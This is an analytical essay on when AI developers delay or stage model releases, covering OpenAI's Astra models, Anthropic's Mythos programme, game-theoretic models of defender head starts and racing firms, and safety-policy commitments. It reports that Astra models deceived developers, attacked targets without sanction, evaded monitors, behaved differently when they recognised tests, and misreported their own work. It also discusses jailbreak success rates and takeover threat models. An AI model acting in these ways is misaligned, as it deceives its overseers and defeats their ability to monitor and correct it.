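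Outside tests soon cast doubt on the second row in particular. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, so it might act differently in real life. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had said were real. The institute and OpenAI used different tests, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour it learned to look for after the Hugging Face incident, but not the wider tendency.

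OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. On 1 September, the company had declined to say when it would launch the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The launch did not depend on the large training run that had resumed on 28 August, because OpenAI was using that run for future versions of Astra.

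Astra did not clearly beat the models that its rivals launched in the same week. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Astra did better in coding, where it matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

These scores limit how much harm the delay could have done. Customers waiting for Astra in August could already use an OpenAI model that was about as good at many tasks. After its launch, Astra was the company's best model for 75 days, until 17 November. A launch on 7 August would have made that 102 days, so the delay cut Astra's time as the best model by at most about a quarter. The true figure must be lower, because OpenAI was still testing the model on 7 August and could hardly have launched it that day.

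### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training again on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company dropped the model because it did not follow instructions closely enough and showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and hadn't done. The model also took actions in other companies' software without asking permission. These were faults in the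 model itself, so the training pause probably did not cause the cancellation, though both came from the same worry about agents exceeding their instructions.

A capability threshold would not have caught these faults, because it measures what a model can do. But after its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. Its case for launching Astra had also depended on the model staying within the limits that users set, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this.

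The timing was awkward for OpenAI. It could have presented the new model at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news broke, and Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI gave up only the top model in its range. It had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gives test results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model related to the cancelled one. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions.

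### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on the intended day in October. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the model launched simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API.

Anthropic had used the gap to launch Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI said that its model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The comparison is therefore inexact. OpenAI also charged 20% less per token for its model than for GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation may have hurt the company in October, but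 OpenAI still had a competitive model in November.

GPT-6.2 Astra was not obviously safer than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, which shows that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI again rated it Critical in cybersecurity, and it was the first model the company had released externally that reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

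OpenAI therefore seems to have required its next model to behave roughly as well as the last one. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it was more deceptive than its predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra passed with results similar to GPT-6 Astra's, though it still showed a milder form of GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness. Mowshowitz objects that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so equal scores mean that OpenAI is "losing ground". This is a good objection, since if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its developer has no reason to expect the same behaviour in real use.

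### Too early or too late?

The main complaint about the September launch was that OpenAI had released a model it found harder to monitor. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described Astra as better at hiding. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that a model can score better for behaviour while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI replied that Astra evaded its monitors mainly when testers told it to. It also said, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported, that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning needed for complex work. OpenAI nevertheless called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious, and four weeks had not been enough to reverse it.

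Jackson thought that OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should be making the decision, since its rivals have every reason to take advantage of a delay. He also expected people to accuse OpenAI of cancelling the model to excite investors, but he doubted the accusation because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Others thought OpenAI's caution burdened other people. OpenAI accepted that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer networks. In November it was still warning that stricter protections might constrain some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. He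 was speaking about AI in general, and delaying one company's model by a few weeks slows AI only slightly. But a few weeks could matter to a bank that needed to find its own security flaws before an attacker did.

### Was OpenAI waiting to learn?

During the delay, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to being sure of it. Despite this bad news, OpenAI launched the model two days after announcing the finding, and it had always intended to release Astra eventually. The finding affected how much protection the model needed but had little effect on whether OpenAI would sell it. Learning it therefore added little to the option value of waiting.

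Only the safeguard tests could have stopped the launch, and OpenAI did not say in its August and September statements what score would have been too low. The delay looks more like time to repair the safeguards than a test of whether to launch. Such a delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to trick the model got past its refusals 41% of the time with Sol and 8.5% of the time with Astra, a drop of about four-fifths. If the 27 days from the first announcement to the launch had produced that whole improvement, and harm fell in proportion, the delay would have been worthwhile as long as the harm expected under the old safeguards was equivalent to more than about five weeks of sales. But OpenAI had been strengthening these protections since February, so the 27 days can't account for all of the improvement. If they produced a quarter of it, the threshold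 would be about 20 weeks of sales.

Crossing the Critical threshold led OpenAI, from 7 August, to monitor Astra more widely and stop work that broke the new rules. But the threshold can't explain the slowdown that began in July.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a much better example of an option. OpenAI had planned the launch for a particular month, then cancelled it after a bad test result. The option was cheaper to use because OpenAI kept the base model and so did not lose most of its investment.

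### Reputation or missing safeguards?

OpenAI had a reputation to repair. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the company as trying to "get its groove back" after an embarrassing incident, while its rivals released models faster. A pause could also reassure employees. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. He also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

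But missing safeguards explain the details of what OpenAI stopped better than concern for its reputation does. OpenAI says it went through its research jobs one at a time, let each resume once it met the new security rules, and moved safety research to the secure systems first. A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced a pause without doing most of that engineering. However, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for which jobs it stopped and for how long.

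The two motives are hard to separate in the Hugging Face incident because it both damaged OpenAI's reputation and exposed gaps in its security. A company worried about either would have paused. They are easier to separate in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI found the model's faults in its own tests before any customer had seen them. But the company had spent the previous few days explaining what its agents had done on government websites, so launching a deceptive model the following month would have been unusually bad for its reputation.

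## Can a developer give some users the model first instead of delaying it for everyone?

A developer can stage a release by giving a model, or some of its abilities, to some users before everyone else. OpenAI did this with Astra, which it gave to selected organisations a few days before paying customers. The developer can learn from the early users, and sometimes charge them, while it can still decide to go no further. What it learns depends on whether it limits the model's abilities or who can use it. In 2019 OpenAI gave everyone a weaker version of GPT-2, while in 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations the full Claude Mythos Preview.

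### GPT-2: a small model for everyone

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position in May, from withholding the full model to releasing it in steps.

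*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI published smaller models first. Larger models write more coherent text, so the company could watch what people did with a small one before publishing the next. OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger models privately. The institutions could use the models only for agreed research, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

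OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. But partners at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on.

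OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but nobody building anything, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums.

After each release, OpenAI could still withhold the next model. In August it said that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans. By then, withholding a model was becoming less useful, because OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers released larger models before November, but OpenAI continued its staged release, partly to give the field a complete example of one.

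### Mythos Preview: the full model for a few

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* contrasts OpenAI, which did not know what GPT-2 would do, with Anthropic, which had already seen how well Mythos could hack. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, for defensive use only, to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

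In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of this programme, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A developer can therefore earn some revenue during a private period, though far less than from general sale. Anthropic said it would publish within 90 days what it had learned. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos to the public.

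On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, covering industries such as power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

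Anthropic may simply have finished its tests that week. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic had not said in any of its Glasswing announcements what test result would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had relaxed its standard.

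The public version was also more restricted. Anthropic reported that Fable passed a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest it performed as well as the partners' model. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Fable as for Mythos Preview, and kept all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. The partners moved to Mythos 5, which was the same model as Fable without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic kept different levels of access after the general release, and in October it opened a three-tier programme that security professionals could apply to.

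### How long should defenders have?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of head start as a game between an AI lab, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who breaks into it. The lab moves first and chooses a number of weeks, W, during which only the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at the same time. The lab can also withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game.

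The defender and the attacker then work on the same undiscovered flaws, each attempting one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn which flaw it fixes. Each step except shipping can fail, and a better model makes success more likely.

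A week's attack on one flaw does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, half a unit if half of users have, and so on. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The lab cares about the defender but also loses money by waiting:

Lab's payoff = defender's welfare − c × W

The defender loses welfare equal to the total damage plus a small amount for its own work, and the lab loses c for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best play, then choose the W that gives the lab the highest payoff.

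Their main result is that giving both sides a better model hardly helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare improves only from −13.8 to −13.2, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The reason is easier to see from how long each side needs. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. With the paper's success rates, the average times for a single flaw are:

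| Models in use | Attacker can strike after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

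Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender having more steps to complete, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in their results the defender was ahead with the two oldest models. The attacker took the lead because attacking skills improved faster. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 4% to 26%, a larger proportional increase than the rise from 9% to 31% in the chance of writing a patch. Better models also don't make users install patches sooner in the game. If a future model improved patching more than attacking, equal access could help the defender.

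A head start gives the defender the advantage again, as the last row shows. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best W is 24 weeks, or 168 days. This improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release. The lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 by waiting, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. Even if the attacker never got the new model, the defender would gain only 3.75, so waiting another 24 weeks would add at most 0.27 to the defender's welfare while the lab lost another 1.2.

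The 24-week figure depends on a delay cost that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from a range in which the lab faces a real choice. If a lab loses $100 million for each week it waits, a cost of 0.05 implies that a single flaw, exploited for a week before anyone patches it, does $2 billion of damage. If the damage were below about $690 million, the lab would do better to release at once than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter wait might still be best.

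The success rates are also guesses, made by one AI model, GPT-5.1, playing five different experts. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates within the range of the experts' disagreement, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. But five copies of one model probably share many errors. The best wait also depends on the number of flaws. It was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. Real software has thousands of flaws, and the calculation becomes too large with more than a handful.

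### What can cut the head start short?

Landolt and colleagues leave out rival labs, and a rival can end the defenders' head start without meaning to. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute found the two about equally good at cyberattacks. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. As Willison pointed out, anyone could already use GPT-5.5. After that, the defenders' advantage depended largely on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

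In the game, a defender with Mythos needs ten weeks to ship its first patch, so 16 days would be almost useless. Real partners worked faster, and many had the model for several weeks before the announcement. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Leaks can also end a head start. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Anthropic could at least cut off such users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes a worse case from 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days and nobody could take them back.

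Adding partners protects more software but makes a leak more likely, a trade-off that Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019. If each partner independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet its security requirements first, which should lower the risk from each one.

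At first, the biggest obstacle was fixing the flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, but only 75 had been patched. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At the pace of the first six weeks, patching the remaining reported flaws and those 827 would have taken about two years, though Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought its count had missed some.

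Anthropic could hardly have learned this from internal tests. It also gives reason to doubt that extra weeks of early access are always the best help. Landolt and colleagues found that the defender's welfare depended most on how quickly patches were written and tested. A maintainer who has no time to fix known flaws gains little from a longer head start. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, far less than the $100 million it gave in free use of the model, although partners could also use the model to write patches.

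### The case against long private periods

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog essay from summer 2026, argues that holding models back from the public may do more harm than good. Its main concern is an AI system taking control from humans, or helping a small group do so. An earlier model inside the company will probably have helped build such a system before it reaches the public. If that earlier model has bad goals, it can pass them on to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene.

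The essay recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model, because otherwise the gap between internal and public models grows. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using Mythos since February. If a model is almost able to do AI research by itself, the essay recommends that the company release it to the public before using it for that research.

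This is a good argument against treating a delayed launch as a pause, but a weaker one against staged release, because giving a model to 50 outside organisations leaves a smaller gap than giving it to none. Public release also has a drawback that the essay concedes may be its biggest: rivals can use the new model to speed up their own research or train their own models on its answers. Anthropic tried to limit this kind of training by having Fable pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Releasing a model before using it internally would also remove the chance to catch its bad behaviour while only staff are using it. The essay acknowledges this concern but favours testing a model first in settings less important than AI research.

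Another complaint is that the public and governments can't respond to abilities they haven't seen. A developer can partly solve this by publishing test results and giving officials access. Anthropic published the Mythos system card and let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model. But Mythos did not reach every agency that needed it. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the chat group got Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A developer could fix that without a public launch by giving such agencies access before companies get it.

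Reading a report about a model is still a poor substitute for using it. The essay argues that broad use shows people what AI can do, and that limited release to outside partners probably misses most of this benefit. It also raises the concern that long private periods will lead to sudden jumps in what the public can use, leaving society less prepared than a series of smaller steps would. Restricted public versions help because people can see most of what a model does without getting its most dangerous abilities.

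They also reduce the harm from delaying benefits. Someone using Fable for ordinary programming waited nine weeks after the Mythos announcement and then got nearly all of the model's capabilities. A biologist had to wait longer, because Fable sent most biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to give a few researchers access without those restrictions. Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, called extra time for trusted security teams "a reasonable trade-off".

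The essay argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That standard for delay is too strict. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could justify a delay of several weeks even if the attacks did not threaten civilisation. The essay also concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and reducing short-term misuse was the purpose of the Mythos programme. Its argument is most persuasive against delays of many months during which the developer uses the model to build the next one.

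### When can early users stand in for the public?

Early users provide good evidence about later ones when both do the same work. Security firms checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Other security teams can expect roughly similar results on similar software, and a developer can use such figures to decide who should get access next.

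Anthropic chose its partners for being trustworthy, so their use of a model can't show how criminals would use it. According to the system card, the company's monitoring of misuse and its rewards for finding jailbreaks would have to rely on its publicly available models, because so few people had Mythos. It therefore made sense to try the new safeguards on a weaker public model first. Ordinary users would attack the safeguards, and any who got through would reach a less dangerous model. The plan's weakness is that attackers will try harder when they have more to gain from a stronger model.

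A small group can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has a 33% chance of affecting at least one of 4,000 early users, but would almost certainly affect at least one of 100,000. Even a common fault can go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it, as OpenAI found when a trial with a small number of users did not stop it from releasing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

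Early users may also hesitate to criticise the company that gave them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets a model early. The board could choose people the developer would not have thought of, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published embarrassing results. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2 gave its partners some protection because the company could block papers only on safety grounds, but OpenAI still judged what counted as unsafe. In June 2026 Anthropic was still choosing its own partners, though it was consulting the US government.

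## Can promises, agreements or government rules change the timing?

A company that wants to resist pressure from rivals can promise not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023. It gave up the central part in 2026, largely because it feared rivals would carry on while it waited.

### What did Anthropic promise?

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, kept this principle. Under that version, if tests were inconclusive and Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold,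 it would also act as though the model had crossed it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to explain why the benefits justify the risks |
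| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever it can't keep the risk acceptable | In two situations that depend on its competitors |

Anthropic must delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, the term means a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

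Neither rule covers an ordinary race, in which a careless rival is close behind. A promise to wait would change the release date most in that situation, but the developer would also lose most by keeping it. The standard of proof also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has no duty to delay when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and that studies that might have settled the question took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. It also said that the US government had shown little interest in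 safety rules, and that some of the protections future models would need, such as security against the most capable spy agencies, were probably beyond any single company.

Qi treats the change as direct confirmation that safety commitments collapse under competition. The change fits that prediction, but Anthropic's other reasons would apply even to a company with no rivals, which would still struggle to interpret its tests and to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

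It is also unclear how much the old promise affected release dates. In its post, Anthropic credits the promise with better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies, but does not mention any launch that the promise postponed. Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule required it to. Anthropic (2026) had clarified a few days earlier that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company can delay a model without having promised to, but its rivals then have less reason to expect the delay.

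A rival can't rely much on even a strict promise if the company can change it quickly. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the trust that elects most of the directors, and the company only has to publish the text by the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) was the fifth in less than five months, though it still included the appendix on competitors. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice before weakening a commitment, a rival could at least rely on it for the next launch or two.

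### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to respond to a careless rival by lowering its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions are fairly strict, since OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and share information showing that its own safeguards are still better.

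The clause could bring a launch forward if the safeguards were delaying it. It is usefully stricter than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done before it can relax its requirements, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay can lapse as soon as the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. A rumour could end that belief, and one apparently led OpenAI to hurry the launch of ChatGPT.

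OpenAI's rules for the Critical level were much stricter on paper. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, twelve days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The promise probably made OpenAI more careful, but it led to only a partial halt.

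### Why is it hard to stop together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model to explain why.

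Two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. Either firm can stop permanently and keep earning from what it has already built. Until both have stopped, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Both firms stop no later than the point where the growth in profit from further progress no longer makes up for the risk of disaster, even for a firm whose rival stands still. At that point either firm can safely stop first, because it knows the other will follow. Competing firms may still go much further than a firm whose rival never got started. In one of the paper's examples, such a firm would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two equal competitors continue to about 3.5, where the rate of disaster is almost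 twice as high.

The problem gets harder when a firm needs time to find out that its rival has stopped. In another example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks at 25% a year from its rival's. Future profit loses value at 10% a year, and a disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. (Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time, so years are an illustration.) If a firm takes a month on average to notice that its rival has stopped, its prospects are:

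| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm stops when it notices | 9.6 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival stops when it notices | 9.1 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |

The firm that stops second does better than the one that stops first, because it keeps improving its product after the other has stopped. Each firm therefore hopes the other will stop first. But holding out for long isn't worthwhile, because each firm loses about 0.6 years of profit from an extra month of racing, slightly more than the 0.5 years it would gain by stopping second. The faster the firms notice each other's decisions, the less either gains by holding out, and the sooner one of them stops.

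If they notice too slowly, both may race forever. In this example, that can happen only if the average delay in noticing is longer than:

(disaster rate − growth from own progress + loss from rival's progress) ÷ (discount rate × growth from own progress)

= (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years

With a delay of fifteen years, there is only a one in sixteen chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes, but racing is so bad for both firms that even this chance is worth taking. Less patient firms would need to see each other stop sooner, within 18 months if future profit lost value at 100% a year.

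The result depends on the firms accepting that the danger is extreme. If the disaster rate in the example were below 50% a year, a firm would keep going even after its rival had stopped, because its profit would grow fast enough to outweigh the risk. Better monitoring doesn't help if firms don't want to stop. Disagreement about the size of the risk may therefore be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the difficulty of monitoring.

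### What does suspicion do?

An agreement can solve the problem of who goes first by naming a date. If each firm is sure the other will stop on that date, it should stop too, because stopping together is worth 10 and continuing until it sees proof is worth only 9.6.

But a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to the same example and find that faster monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop:

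| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | They may stop together on an agreed date, or race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | They always race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so they may avoid racing forever |

When news travels slowly, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is dangerous, so a firm may as well trust the agreed date. Somewhat faster news reduces that danger enough to make waiting tempting, and the agreed date is no longer effective. A firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow in time only when news travels faster still.

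The firms do much better with more trust. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, and news takes a month on average to arrive, two willing firms will race forever at most 0.3% of the time. But trust doesn't help against a rival who won't stop. If the 50% is accurate and the firms' intentions are independent, both are willing only a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters of cases, at least one firm continues until disaster strikes, however quickly the other notices.

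An agreement on launch dates would be easy to check because competitors can see a launch immediately. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing AI, not releasing it, so delaying a launch wouldn't reduce it. An agreement to stop training would deal with that danger, but a developer can't easily prove that it isn't training a model somewhere, and it could start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, whereas OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run within weeks of disclosing its pause in August 2026.

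### Can rivals legally agree to wait?

Competition law may discourage developers from making such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

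Public statements in favour of caution are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suspicion behind the lawsuit is not absurd, because firms can profit by waiting together. In Qi's model of a race between two firms, when the first to launch gets 70% of the market, each firm earns about 0.21. If both kept a promise to wait until 2.40, the date a firm without rivals would choose, each would earn 0.36. A court would have to decide whether the firms were protecting the public, their profits or both.

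With the same numbers, a promise alone may fail because a firm that broke the agreement just before 2.40 would earn 0.50, about 40% more than by keeping it. Qi finds that voluntary commitments work if rivals can detect a breach and punish it, but the punishment would have to remove at least that extra gain. Damage to the firm's reputation might be enough if customers cared about the promise, but probably not if they mainly wanted the new model.

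On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

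A shared number would make it easier for companies to tell when a rival had reached the limit. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. This objection is strong because reinforcement learning was the stage of training OpenAI had paused that summer. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

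### Does a compulsory wait make models worse?

A government could avoid the problem of trust by making every developer wait, but Qi argues that this would backfire. Under the proposed rule, a firm announces that its model is finished and then waits for a fixed period before releasing it. The firm can't change the model during the wait, much as a drug company can't reformulate a drug during regulatory review. According to Qi, firms would compete to announce first. They would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release worse models on the same day as they would have without the rule.

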